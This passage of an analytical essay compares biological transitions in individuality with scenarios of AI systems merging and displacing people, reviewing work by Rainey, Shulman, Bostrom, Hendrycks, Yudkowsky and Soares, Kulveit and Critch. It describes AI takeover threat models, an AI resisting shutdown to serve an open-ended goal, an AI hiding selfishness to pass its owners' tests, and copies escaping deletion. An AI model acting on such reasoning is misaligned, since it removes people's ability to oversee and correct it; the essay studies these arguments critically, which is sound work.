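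*Recurrent symbiont recruitment from fungal parasites in cicadas* (Matsuura, Moriyama and colleagues, 2018) examined 219 insects from 24 Japanese species. All 24 species had *Sulcia*, but only nine still had *Hodgkinia*. The other 15 had a yeast-like fungus instead. *Hodgkinia* had disappeared at least three separate times, and probably more. A smaller survey, *Segregation of endosymbionts in complex symbiotic system of cicadas*, found a similar pattern among six species, with *Hodgkinia* in two and fungi in four.

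*Hodgkinia* probably became replaceable because living inside insects had damaged its genome. Inside an insect, a bacterium no longer needs many of its genes, so natural selection stops removing mutations in them. Only a few bacteria get into each egg, which allows harmful mutations to spread by chance, and the bacteria seldom meet others from which they could acquire new genes. *Hodgkinia*'s genome is typically under 150,000 DNA letters long. In some cicadas it has broken into dozens of small circles with a few genes each, and the insect has to carry all of them to get the benefit of one working bacterium.

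The replacements are close relatives of *Ophiocordyceps*, fungi that infect and kill cicadas. Matsuura and colleagues sequenced one of the domesticated fungi and found that it could probably make almost all amino acids and vitamins, far more than *Hodgkinia* had supplied. That fungus can still grow in a laboratory dish, whereas most of the others can't, perhaps because it joined its host more recently. If that explanation is right, the new partners are losing the ability to live outside their hosts, as *Hodgkinia* did.

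Every species has kept *Sulcia*, even though the fungus appears able to make most of what *Sulcia* makes. That is harder to explain if wholes always discard parts they no longer need. The two may not be fully interchangeable, or there may not have been enough time for the loss. *Unity Makes Strength*, a review of insect partnerships, reports that insects rarely lose *Sulcia*, while other old partners have disappeared many times, mostly after "healthier" ones arrived. In some insects, a third partner joined the two failing ones and all three stayed. So a capable newcomer puts an old part at risk but doesn't always displace it.

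### Ants without workers

Some ant species have stopped producing workers. *Teleutomyrmex schneideri*, a tiny species first found in the Swiss Alps, lives in the nests of another ant and often rides on the back of the host queen. It produces only queens and males. The host's workers feed them and raise their young, doing the work that the species' own workers would otherwise do.

Living off a host has drawbacks for these parasites. In 2021, Lukas Schrader and colleagues compared three species of parasitic leaf-cutting ants with their hosts and found that the parasites had lost many genes for smell receptors, which ants use to recognise nestmates and coordinate a colony. Parasites of this kind are nearly always rare, and they can't outlive their hosts.

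People who lived entirely on the labour of machines would be more like the parasitic ants than like the workers those ants have lost, and AI would be more like the host. They would have given up their own workforce because another was available, and their survival would depend on a system whose workings they no longer understood. The host ants get nothing in return and continue only because they fail to detect or remove the parasites, which a more capable host could do.

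### Could people and AI become one individual?

Rainey and the evolutionary biologist Michael Hochberg apply this history to AI in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), an opinion article in *PNAS*. They begin with an AI system spread throughout society, "diffuse in structure, nonreplicating, yet unified in function". It advises people and mediates between them, learns from the results, and gradually changes how they behave. Over time, people and the system could become so dependent on each other that natural selection would act on them as a unit.

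The article compares the result to a complex cell. AI would coordinate behaviour, memory and decisions, much as the nucleus coordinates the cell, and people would provide reproduction, energy and bodies. *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), a summary from Rainey's own institute, the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, lists some early signs. AI already influences which partners people meet, which careers they enter and what education they can get, and people who rely on it for memory and decisions may find it hard to manage without it.

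Dependence between people and AI would create an evolutionary individual only if children also inherited the pairing and some pairings left more descendants than others. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, Rainey argued that this needs no new biology, because copying the software from parents' devices to their children's would be enough. He considered such a transition "imminently realizable", but thought it highly improbable that people would evolve sterile castes like those of ants.

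Selection would be slow, even though copying may be easy. Suppose that couples who use one version of an assistant raise 2.2 children on average while other couples raise 2, and that everyone keeps their parents' version and marries someone with the same one. The favoured version gains 10% on its rival each generation. If it starts with 1% of the population, it will have just under 10% after 25 generations, or more than 600 years. Developers now replace their models within months. Copying whole firms, which Rainey also discusses, could be faster because a firm can open a branch in a year.

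People also currently get their AI from companies rather than from their parents. These companies sell the same model to millions of unrelated customers and can persuade them to switch. Inheritance helps align partners' interests. A bacterium that travels only in a cicada's eggs does well when the cicada has many young, whereas a flu virus, which spreads between strangers, can do well while making its hosts ill. A model that spreads through sales is closer to the virus in this respect, because its success depends on customers continuing to use and pay for it, and hardly at all on whether they have children.

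### Who would control whose reproduction

In the first complex cells, the archaeal partner gave rise to the nucleus, which came to control the other partner, the mitochondrion. Rainey argues in *Autogenic transitions in individuality* that being first, or even having made the other partner, gives a partner no special position. Selection on a combination of humans and AI would favour whichever part was better at coordinating reproduction, development and the flow of information, and that might be the AI.

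For now, developers decide which AI models to copy, and the models can at most influence who has children with whom. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* describes how this could change without any AI reproducing by itself. Institutions might allow people to have children only while attached to a particular AI system. Human fertility would then depend on the system's survival. But a government or other authority would have to impose that rule, so at first some people would be using AI to control others.

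In a summary from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, Hochberg calls such a change "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", since past transitions produced more complex and stable forms of life, though the parts lost their autonomy. The added complexity and stability benefit the whole. A mitochondrion has no plans and presumably feels nothing when its genes move elsewhere, whereas people would care about losing control over where they live or whether they have children. The institute adds that the outcome will depend less on technology than on how societies and governments shape the relationship.

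This proposal also competes with the scenario in which AI needs nobody, because its human–AI individual depends on people for energy and bodies. If machines supplied both, people's remaining role would be reproduction, which is useful to such a system only as a source of more humans. People would then be in the same position as *Hodgkinia* after the fungus arrived.

### How far the comparison holds

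In these cases, wholes have usually kept their parts for as long as nothing else did the same job. Both sides of the debate can cite this pattern. Mitochondria have lasted more than a billion years in almost every complex cell, which suggests that necessary parts are very secure. *Monocercomonoides* and the cicadas suggest that a long history doesn't protect a part once a substitute is available. The disagreement is therefore about whether AI and robots will be able to replace people in every task the system needs, which can't be settled with evidence from biology.

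The pattern is also less reassuring than it sounds, partly because we see only the lineages that survived. A cell that lost its mitochondria before it had a substitute would have died and left no descendants for biologists to study. Biologists therefore can't tell from surviving lineages how often a whole has died from losing an essential part too early. If a system of AIs removed the people who maintained its power stations, it might fail soon afterwards, but too late to help those people.

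The comparison also fails because people can see a substitute coming. They can tax machines, restrict them or decline to build them, whereas the bacterium *Hodgkinia* could not keep out the fungus that replaced it or demand a share of what the fungus produced. People can also own the machines, much as a retired shareholder can live on the profits of a company that no longer needs their work. Law and custom already support children, the very old and people too ill to work, and organelles have no equivalent. These arrangements are the best reason to doubt that people would be eliminated as a redundant bacterium can be.

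But foresight also speeds up replacement. *Monocercomonoides*'s ancestor acquired its bacterial genes by accident, and biologists know of very few cases in which complex cells have lost their mitochondria. Companies are deliberately trying to build machines that can do human work, and they can test thousands of designs and copy the best one everywhere at once. Abilities could also be lost faster. *Hodgkinia*'s genome degraded over many generations of mutation, whereas people could lose the skill of running a power grid within a working lifetime if nobody trained new engineers. Their genes would not have changed, so they could relearn the skill if somebody had kept the manuals and the machines still allowed them access to the grid.

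## Arguments that AI systems would merge into one whole

Computers copy software more faithfully than cells copy DNA, so copies of one AI might cooperate as closely as the cells of a body do. Carl Shulman developed this idea into an argument for the cohesion step in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010). He wrote about emulations, hypothetical programs that model a particular person's brain closely enough to do that person's job.

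### Why copies might sacrifice themselves

People work much better at some times than at others. A company could save an emulation at its best moment, rested and alert, start a fresh copy for each short job, and delete that copy afterward. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. The company could also try different kinds of training on thousands of copies, keep the best performer as the template for the next round, and delete the rest.

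An emulation that cared about its own survival would try to escape all this deletion. Shulman therefore expected an advantage for groups, which he called superorganisms, whose members would accept deletion for shared aims. Some people might readily accept deletion. In a survey he cites, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives when a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Slightly fewer thought that the person dies. On the first view, being replaced by a copy made last night is no worse than forgetting what has happened since. Other people would die for a cause, as soldiers do. Such people could be rare, since a company needs to find only one and can then make as many copies as it likes.

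Competition would favor superorganisms over ordinary emulations. Suppose an hour of computing costs $10 and an emulation earns $50 in that time. Owners will run more copies, which lowers wages and raises the price of computing until both reach, say, $20. A superorganism whose members do 20% more work earns $24 from the same hardware, so it can outbid ordinary emulations, which then can't afford to run. Shulman thought such groups could come to dominate an unregulated market, and that a country that banned them might fall behind one that didn't.

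He also considered war between two powers. Each could destroy the other by striking first, but would lose 90% of its own population to retaliation. Individuals who care about themselves would face a 90% chance of death. A superorganism could restore its losses from saved files once it had rebuilt the hardware, so retaliation would deter it much less.

Today's AI agents fit part of this argument better than emulations do. Developers already run many copies of one model and end them when a task is over. Emulations would inherit the human fear of death, but a language model might not have that fear. If it doesn't, its owner could get most of these productivity gains without any special loyalty among the copies. The pressure towards superorganisms that Shulman describes is strongest when the workers would otherwise resist.

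### Hamilton's rule for exact copies

Hamilton's rule, *rb* > *c*, shows how much exact copying could matter, because relatedness, *r*, is 1 between exact copies and only 0.5 between full siblings. Suppose a tired emulation would earn enough to pay for six more copies, while a fresh replacement would earn enough for ten. If the tired emulation steps aside, *c* is 6 and *b* is 10. Between exact copies, *rb* is 10, which is more than 6, so a willingness to step aside spreads. If the two were only as closely related as siblings, *rb* would be 5, and emulations that refused to step aside would do better.

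In Shulman's scheme, each new copy starts from the same saved state, much as an animal grows from a single egg. The group deletes each copy after a short time, before its values can drift far.

The analogy holds less well for goals. Hamilton's rule is about what copies inherit, whereas cooperation between AIs depends on each one's goals. A copied emulation keeps the original's motives, but a language model gets much of its immediate goal from whoever is using it. Two identical copies can therefore work for rival bidders on the same contract, and each will try to beat the other, as a chess program does when it plays against itself. Conversely, unrelated programs could cooperate fully if they had the same goal. Identical code (*r* = 1) is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for full cooperation. Shulman's argument allows for this because he defines a superorganism by its shared aims.

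Biologists measure relatedness (*r*) against the average of the competing population. If copies of one model made up that whole population, natural selection would have no variants to act on. Hamilton's rule also counts offspring, which for present AI means copies that a company decides to run. A copy that gives way to another therefore leaves more copies behind only if the company sees a benefit in that behavior.

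### From many groups to one

Even if Shulman is right about copies, his argument leads first to several large groups, each descended from a different original. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson doubted that these groups would grow much further. He observed that evolution and human history have produced strong loyalty on small scales, as in a brain or a team, and much less in a species or a nation. Copies that take on different tasks adapt to them, and there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned into one mind. A group that keeps returning to a single version avoids this problem but loses much of its ability to innovate.

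Hanson also thought that property, contracts and trade would secure most of the gains more efficiently. For example, an emulation could agree before being copied that the copy would start with certain resources and end when it could no longer pay for itself. He accepted that copies with the same intensive training would coordinate more easily, so organisations might become somewhat larger than today's, but he saw no reason for them to encompass a civilisation.

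Language models weaken Hanson's point about specialisation, because a single model can write software, translate and answer legal questions without changing its weights. His point about contracts is stronger, since rival companies already use them to cooperate without sharing goals, and AIs working for those companies could do the same.

Shulman suggests that many groups could become one through a treaty. Two superorganisms that distrust each other could form joint inspection teams with copies from each side, and run them inside a program that both sides could read. The inspectors could send only short, public messages, to keep them from smuggling out secrets, and each could raise the alarm independently. The teams would regularly return to their saved states, so they would forget what they had seen. As more groups joined, they could build a worldwide order. They would do this to avoid a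 contest in which anyone who refused a risky change to their own minds fell behind.

Such a merger would produce what Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, calls a singleton. A singleton must be able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control major features of its domain, such as taxes and the allocation of territory, but it can otherwise take almost any form. It could even arise without a government, if all advanced societies came to hold the same basic values, or if one moral code spread because its followers favoured one another.

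A singleton has the greatest possible cohesion in decision-making, but it need not be a superorganism. A democratic world republic would be a singleton even if its citizens lived independently and disagreed about most things. An ant colony, by contrast, is highly integrated but has no central decision-maker, since the queen lays eggs but doesn't give orders. The scenario could therefore involve either a single machine ruler or a mass of interdependent machines that nobody rules.

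Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton. One of his reasons is the historical trend towards larger political units, for which he cites Wright's *Nonzero*. The recent record is mixed. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 now, mainly because empires broke up. Bostrom also argued that a group with a decisive lead in AI could stop others from catching up. Better surveillance and lie detection could make a world order easier to enforce, though he noted that cryptography could make it harder.

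### Schneider's Global Brain Argument

Shulman and Bostrom describe agents that merge for a purpose. The philosopher Susan Schneider (2024), in *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, argues that a global brain could form without anyone intending it, as companies connect their products. Her argument has four premises:

1. AI becomes "hyperintelligent".
2. At least one hyperintelligent AI is a global brain, with an integrated worldwide presence on the internet that includes leading apps and search engines or works with them.
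3. People become nodes in this system, exchanging information with it in both directions.
4. If the first three premises hold, those people are part of a global brain.

She concludes that people connected in this way become part of a global brain.

Schneider considers the first premise already true. She uses "hyperintelligent" broadly, for an AI that surpasses people in every respect or for a "savant" with some abilities far beyond ours and some serious deficits. Language models fit the second description because they can draw on much of the internet in seconds but also invent facts. She considers the third premise already true as well, because social media feeds learn from their users and influence them in return. This makes a person scrolling through a feed a two-way node, unlike a camera that only sends pictures of a beach.

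The argument therefore depends entirely on the second premise. To count as a global brain, a system must be a complex adaptive system, like an economy or a flock of birds, in which many parts adjust to one another and produce behaviour that is hard to predict from the parts. It must also have many of the abilities of a human brain, such as memory and attention. It may pursue goals of its own, or an organisation may control it, in which case Schneider calls it "leashed in". She doesn't claim to know whether such a system exists, partly because governments may have secret ones, but she expects the premise to become true within five to ten years if current trends continue.

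Schneider's main evidence is commercial. Google's email, maps, documents and search share data and work smoothly together, and adding more general AI makes them more useful. But she also notes that Google makes it inconvenient to combine its services with a competitor's. The profit motive therefore leads companies to integrate their own services while keeping them separate from competitors' services. This supports her premise, which requires only "one or more" global brains, better than it supports the idea of a single one.

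Even if the argument succeeds, it would not establish the scenario, because it includes people in the global brain and gives no reason to think that the system could run without them. Being a node is also a fairly loose kind of membership. Everyone who shops is a two-way node in the world economy, which has no goals of its own.

### Controlling a system made of many AIs

Schneider draws a more practical lesson about what she calls the megasystem control problem. Developers test and correct their own models, but nobody is responsible for what happens when thousands of models from different companies interact. She compares studying one model at a time to watching a single bird in order to understand a flock.

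Very simple programs can show the problem. Suppose two shops sell the same $20 book. One shop's program sets its price 30% above its rival's, and the rival's program sets its price 1% below the first shop's. Each round of adjustment multiplies the price by 1.3 × 0.99, or 1.287, so after ten rounds the book costs about $250. Both programs have done exactly what their owners asked, and inspecting either one alone would reveal no fault.

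The problem gets worse if nobody knows which programs belong to the system. Schneider expects this because one app can serve several networks at once, and some participants may be hidden. People might then not know which system was influencing them or which one to switch off.

However, a system can be uncontrollable without being united. The two pricing programs affect each other strongly but have no common goal, and a third shop selling the book for $20 would take their customers. Schneider thinks AIs might form "warring factions" as well as alliances. The megasystem problem is a good reason to monitor interactions between AIs, but it is weak evidence that those interactions will produce a single agent.

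### Why machines would be the largest nodes

Around 2001, Bill Hibbard's *Network Diameter and Emotional Values in the Global Brain* used the mathematics of networks to argue that a global brain made of people and machines might still come to depend mostly on the machines. A network's diameter, in his sense, is the average number of steps on the shortest path between two nodes. For *N* nodes with *k* links each, the diameter is at least roughly log *N* / log *k*. Hibbard cites research suggesting that mammal brains, from mice to whales, keep a diameter of about 2.6 because larger brains have more connections per neuron. He thought a short diameter was needed for learning, since feedback has to reach a neuron while the stimulus is still present.

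People can't add connections in this way. Hibbard estimated that a person can know about 200 people well. With 8 billion people and 200 links each, the formula gives a diameter of about 4.3. Everybody would need more than 6,000 close contacts to bring it down to 2.6. A machine that could talk to everyone at once would reduce it to about 2, because any two people would be linked through the machine. Hibbard concluded that the largest nodes of a growing global brain must eventually be machines, and that their size would give them more influence over its values than people have.

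The calculation shows that people would make poor hubs, but it depends on the comparison with a mammal's brain. Hibbard acknowledges that people, unlike neurons, can use memory to make up for slow feedback, but says that human memory is limited. Science and markets do learn through long chains of people, but slowly, so his argument is best read as one about speed and scale. A global brain that had to learn quickly would need machines at its centre, though people could still be its outer nodes.

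Hibbard also expected a monopoly, because he assumed that the value of an intelligent server grows with the square of its number of users. By this rule, one server with 8 billion users is worth twice as much as two servers with 4 billion each. The rule suits AI assistants less well than telephone networks, because a person can get good answers from an assistant that few others use, whereas telephone customers want to reach each other. Hibbard hoped people would design the largest machines to be unselfish, but warned that companies and governments would have motives to do otherwise.

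### Selection for rivalry

Hendrycks expects competition between AIs to favour selfishness. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023), he describes companies giving their agents different goals and limits. One company might tell its agent never to break the law, while a less scrupulous one might tell its agent not to get caught. The second agent has more options, so it will tend to do better, and other companies will copy it. Groups of altruists are similarly unstable, because a selfish member can accept help without giving any. If such contests continued, AIs could end up "locked in perpetual conflict".

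But Hendrycks also expects AIs to favour one another over people. People share no ancestry with AIs, so their relatedness, *r*, is effectively 0, and no benefit to people, *b*, could make *rb* exceed a positive cost. He states the inequality backwards, but this doesn't affect the conclusion. He adds that AIs could maintain millions of relationships at once and form collective intelligences too complex for people to join. These claims are compatible with perpetual conflict if AIs cooperate within groups and fight other groups, as he says chimpanzees do.

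Hendrycks and Shulman disagree less than they seem to. Selection within a group favours members that exploit the others, while selection between groups favours groups that prevent this. Shulman's superorganisms prevent it by deleting copies, so their success depends on how reliably they do this. A single copy that escaped deletion could multiply like a cancer, and if its numbers doubled every hour, it would have more than a million descendants after 20 hours. Members will cooperate within their groups and compete only with other groups if the groups can stop such escapes; otherwise they will compete within their groups too.

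Boudry and Friederich, who compare AI development to dog breeding, consider whether a selfish AI might hide its selfishness to pass its owners' tests. They object that this assumes the trait that selection was supposed to explain. Müller and colleagues answer that breeders can judge complex AIs only by their behaviour, and so may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Neither position offers much support for a global merger. A company that pays for an agent wants it to be loyal, and would consider it defective if it joined forces with a competitor's agent. While breeders remain in charge, they will tend to select against cohesion between different companies' agents, except where both companies profit from it.

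States have even stronger reasons to keep their systems apart. A government that let its military AI merge with an enemy's would give up its defence. Only victory by one side, or a treaty with inspections as thorough as those Shulman imagines, would remove this obstacle.

### A society of minds

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, reject the idea that AI will become a single mind. They expect its growth to be plural and social, with billions of people working alongside hundreds of billions, and eventually trillions, of AI agents. In their view, earlier leaps in intelligence came from new forms of social organisation. For example, a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand the economy those accounts made possible, and the system as a whole was more capable than he was. They expect intelligence to grow "like a city",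 through changing combinations of people and AIs.

Evans and colleagues draw part of their evidence from their earlier finding that models trained to reason, such as DeepSeek-R1, simulate debates between different perspectives while working on a problem. Strengthening this conversational style made the models more accurate. Evans and colleagues conclude that reasoning is social even within one mind. The finding does suggest that a capable system needs internal disagreement. But the debate takes place within one model and ends in one answer, so it is also a case of many voices forming a single whole, and Bostrom's singleton could contain just as much variety.

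Evans and colleagues make a stronger case about institutions. A court works because judges, lawyers and juries have defined roles, whoever fills them, and they want similar roles for AI agents. For example, they propose that a labour department's AI should audit companies' hiring algorithms, and that AIs in different branches of government should check one another. Such arrangements could keep power divided even among very capable machines. However, these are only proposals, and the claim that "humans remain in the loop" describes how the institutions should work. The comparison with a city doesn't guarantee that people would stay involved, because a city made up only of AIs could be just as plural.

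### Displacement without a merger

Competing AIs could make people unnecessary without ever becoming one system. For example, a mining company, a chipmaker, a power company and a robot builder might each be run by an AI that distrusts the others. None could survive alone, because the chipmaker needs electricity and the power company needs robots to repair its lines. Each buys what it needs from the others and seeks only its own profit. If machines do every job more cheaply than people can, none of the four has a business reason to hire anyone. Together they would be self-sufficient, even though no one planned this and they share no goal.

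Rival carmakers and tractor makers replaced most working horses in rich countries within a few decades, while trying to put one another out of business. In Hendrycks's scenario, people are replaced in a similar way, as each company hands decisions to AI because its competitors do.

Cohesion would still affect how people fared. In a divided world, people might find an ally among the competing systems, but any system that devoted many resources to them would risk falling behind the rest. A singleton would have no competitors, so it could reserve land and energy for people at no risk to itself. Bostrom points out that it could also deliberately change which traits succeed, and so prevent competition from producing a terrible outcome. If its goals were bad, though, people could not flee to another country, and no rival could overthrow it.

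## Arguments that the whole would drop people

In the scenario's last step, AI systems stop supporting people even though they could continue. Writers on AI give two main reasons why this might happen. One is that an AI with its own goals would use up the resources people need to live. The other is that companies and governments would gradually stop serving people they no longer needed, without any AI turning against anyone. Wright (2025) discussed both in *Two Visions of AI Apocalypse (Robert Wright & David Krueger)* with Krueger, an AI researcher who co-wrote the main paper on the gradual version.

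### Intelligence and values

According to the orthogonality thesis, a machine could be far cleverer than people without being wiser or treating them well. Shapira describes intelligence and morality as separate dimensions, so that a superintelligence could also love to murder. Bostrom, who named the thesis, wrote that in principle almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal.

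A navigation program, for example, can find the shortest route between two towns by scoring each possible route by its length and picking the one with the lowest score. If a programmer reverses the scoring, the same program finds the longest route, using the same map and search method. Improving its search method would not make it choose short routes again.

The thesis is about what could exist, so it doesn't show that developers are likely to build an indifferent AI. Developers choose what to reward in training, and language models learn first from human writing, which is full of moral judgements. They may be able to build in some care for people. The thesis only means that they can't count on intelligence alone to produce that care.

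Shapira makes an exception for living things, because no animal can take over the world alone. Animals sleep, fall ill and need others to support them, so clever ones tend to develop some give and take. A self-sufficient machine system would have no such need. Wright suggested to Shapira that AIs with feelings might sympathise with people, though he called the idea science fiction for now. Factory farms are a reason to doubt that such feelings would protect people, since humans run them despite knowing what pain is like.

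### Why an AI might seek power

Wright asked Yudkowsky in an interview about 15 years ago why an AI would seek power at all. People want power because of their evolutionary history, which a machine does not share. The usual answer is that power is an instrumental goal, something worth pursuing because it helps with almost any other aim, as do money, computers and staying switched on.

Suppose an AI's job is to calculate as many digits of pi as possible, and each year there is a 10% chance that its owners will switch it off. On average it will run for ten years. If it could cut the risk to 1% a year, it would run for an average of a hundred years and calculate ten times as many digits. Survival isn't part of its goal, but reducing the risk of being switched off would serve that goal as well as calculating ten times faster.

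The example depends on the words "as many as possible". An AI that had to find only the first million digits would finish almost at once and would gain nothing from another century. Developers can also train an AI to accept being switched off. Most tasks people give AI agents today have an end, which makes the argument less worrying for those tasks. But a goal such as maximising a company's revenue has no end.

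Hinton's warning in 2023 made Wright take Yudkowsky's arguments seriously. Wright now believes that laboratory studies and the behaviour of AIs in use have borne out much of what Yudkowsky said about subordinate goals such as power and deception. He is less sure that an AI would develop entirely new goals that nobody gave it, but he can't rule that out. Being unable to refute an argument is a good reason to take it seriously, but it doesn't show that the conclusion is likely. That may be why Wright still gives extinction a low probability.

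### An AI that is indifferent to people

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published the fullest version of this argument in September 2025, in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They point out that engineers now grow an AI's behaviour through training instead of writing it line by line, and can't read the AI's goals from the result. Natural selection led people to seek energy-rich food by giving them a taste for sweetness, but people then invented sweeteners that contain almost no energy. In the same way, an AI that developers reward for helping people might end up pursuing a goal that only resembles helping them.

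Yudkowsky and Soares then argue that very few such goals would be best served by keeping people around. A superhuman AI could build better workers than people and would have little to gain from trading with them. Even if it wanted company, it could design something it liked more. But it would have a use for the land, energy and materials that people depend on. Its factories and power stations might give off so much heat that people could not survive. It might also get rid of people early, in case they built a rival AI.

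El Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025), in *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?*, call this reasoning speculative. They objected that no AI had shown it could improve itself autonomously, but that objection has weakened as AI has taken on more of AI research. They also argue that a model's opacity doesn't prove it has a strategy of its own. This criticism is still fair, because developers who can't tell what an AI's goals are have no evidence that those goals are deadly, though they also have no grounds for assuming they are harmless.

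The final step, from indifference to extinction, depends on how much an AI would give up by sparing people. The Earth receives about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so an AI that could build in space could leave people all of that light and lose almost nothing. Yudkowsky has replied that a man with $170 billion can easily afford to give away $77, which is about the same fraction of his fortune, but won't necessarily do it when asked.

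This is a good reply if the AI doesn't care about people at all. But by the same arithmetic, a little care might be enough. If an AI's developers failed to make it share human values but left it with a faint preference for people's survival, it might spare them their sunlight, since it would give up almost nothing by doing so. People would be in more danger before the AI could build in space, when it would need the same land and power stations as they do. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument therefore requires either that alignment fail almost completely or that the AI be in a hurry. They give reasons to expect both, but nobody has shown that either would happen.

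### Would machines need a living planet?

James Lovelock, the British scientist known for the Gaia hypothesis, thought machines would have a selfish reason to protect life. The hypothesis is that living things and their surroundings together keep the Earth habitable. In his book *Novacene* (2019), he predicted that electronic beings would soon think thousands of times faster than people. The Sun is slowly getting brighter, and living things help keep the planet cool, partly by removing carbon dioxide from the air. Overheating would harm the machines too, so Lovelock expected them to join people in looking after the living world.

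If Lovelock is right, machines would need forests, algae and soil microbes to keep the Earth cool, and none of these depend on people. People are warming the planet, so a machine that cared only about the Earth's temperature might prefer fewer of them. Machines would also have plenty of time to build a sunshade instead, because the Sun brightens by only about 1% every 100 million years.

The Scientific American opinion article *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future* finds hope in the opposite idea, that machines and people need different things. Machines don't need oxygen or organic food, so people might persuade them to mine the outer planets and leave the Earth alone. This seems a more promising basis for coexistence than Lovelock's, but machines would have to be open to persuasion and reach space without first using up too much of the Earth.

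### Losing influence without a takeover

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of their civilisation even if no AI ever tried to take it. People keep institutions serving their interests partly by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Institutions also need people to do the work, so an institution that treats them badly enough stops functioning. Kulveit and colleagues think the influence this gives people is easy to underestimate because nobody has seen a society without it.

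The economic argument is that people now make most things, and make them for other people. In the United States, workers have received about 60% of national income for more than a century, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. But a company that requires human review of its AI's decisions will be slower than one that doesn't, and may go out of business. At first, people might grow richer while making a smaller share of the decisions. Later, if wages collapsed, as some economic models predict, AI-run companies could outbid people for land and energy until even food became too expensive for them.

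Governments depend on people for taxes, soldiers and officials. A soldier can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a government that alienates its whole army may fall. Kulveit and colleagues say the state's need for educated, cooperative citizens helped turn South Korea and Taiwan into democracies. If AI companies paid most of the taxes and machines did the policing, a government would lose less by ignoring its citizens. It could also use AI to predict and prevent protests.

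Kulveit and colleagues also make a less familiar argument about culture. Until now, ideas have needed human minds to spread, so a belief that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them. AIs could keep such a belief going without any human followers. Kulveit and colleagues see a small, mostly harmless precedent in "Sydney", the moody and sometimes hostile personality of a Microsoft chatbot in early 2023. Users and journalists wrote about Sydney, and developers trained later models on text that included their writing. Even unrelated models could then adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting.

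Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one institution to correct another can move the problem elsewhere. For example, if a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would depend on a government that no longer depended on them. Taxation has historically given citizens a claim to representation, but here the money would flow from the government to them.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account includes only feedback that makes matters worse, when societies also push back through protest, regulation and open conflict. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's metaphor that technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. People also react to what they expect. If enough customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail, however sound it was. Similarly, fear of powerful AI could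 cause an upheaval before such AI exists. Jedlička calls this upheaval a social singularity.

This is a serious gap in the argument, although Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people wouldn't notice and stop the process. They answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, which would make resistance harder but doesn't show that it would fail. The timing of resistance may matter more, because a strike works best while employers still need workers, but people may be angriest after they have lost their jobs. If Jedlička is right that people respond to the prospect of change, they might act while they can still withhold their labour.

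### Companies that trade only with one another

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, tells a more detailed story about the economy in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In it, software companies sell an assistant that studies a business's finances and staff and recommends more profitable decisions. It works so well that managers let it take over their jobs, and companies that don't use it fall behind. Highly automated companies in materials, construction, property and utilities begin to trade with one another. Factories whose robots can build almost anything join them, and together they form what Critch calls a production web, which needs nothing from any other company.

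For a while everyone seems to benefit. Workers retire on generous terms and goods are very cheap, so competition regulators, who look for harm to consumers, find none. The companies stop using banks because banks are too slow, and regulators lose track of what the companies are doing. By the time people realise that the companies' aims are incompatible with human survival, they depend on the companies too heavily to shut them down. The companies gradually use up or ruin the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need and machines don't.

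Critch then varies the story, so that in one version engineers lose their jobs before managers do, and in another the banks automate and keep up. The ending stays the same because the pressure to produce more is always there. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others carry on and the straggler catches up. Stopping or fixing a single AI company would therefore achieve little, so Critch wants people to reduce the competitive pressure as well.

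But competition alone doesn't explain why everybody dies. If the AI managers faithfully served their shareholders, they would notice the shareholders running out of air and put as much effort into oxygen as they had put into steel. In Critch's story they don't, because the companies have goals that nobody fully understands, left over from training that rewarded productive business practices. The story therefore relies on a failure of alignment, as Yudkowsky and Soares's argument does, but the failure is spread over many systems and takes longer to matter.

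Competition could still make such a failure more likely. A board that meets its AI chief executive every week can correct small misunderstandings, but its company will be slower than a rival whose board meets once a year. Each board might give up control while wishing that all of them would stop. It is an open question whether they could agree to stop or governments could make them. Airlines compete fiercely and still follow common safety rules, so competition can have limits.

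### Who would own the machines?

In *Ascended Economy?* (Slate Star Codex, 2016), the blogger Scott Alexander imagines an economy that grows forever without serving anyone. He starts with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. It replaces its inventor, workers and chief executive with machines, and then an automated investment fund buys it. Its customers, once parents driving children to football, are now companies that ship raw materials to other companies. Each change raises profits, but by the end the business serves no human purpose.

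Alexander reduces this to two companies, one that turns steel into mining robots and one that uses mining robots to produce steel. They can keep growing without any other customers. Suppose a robot takes 10 tonnes of steel to build and mines enough ore for 15 tonnes before it wears out. If the companies put all their steel into new robots, each generation of robots is 1.5 times as large as the last, and after 20 generations there are more than 3,000 times as many.

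Alexander himself raised the main objection on *Slate Star Codex*. People founded the first companies to sell things to people, and later companies supply those companies, so demand should always lead back to people. People should also be the "stockholders of last resort", since they put up the original money. He thought a closed loop could form only by accident, perhaps through a long chain of companies that each slightly misread what the next one wanted. If each of 100 links preserved 99% of the original purpose, only about 37% would survive to the end. This assumes that nobody along the chain checks what the final customers want.

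*Mises Defeats the Robot Overlords* (2016), a reply on a free-market economist's blog, relies on property rights. If people own the iron mines, the robots can't multiply without the owners' permission. This is correct, though incomplete, and courts already defend heirs who did nothing to earn their fortunes.

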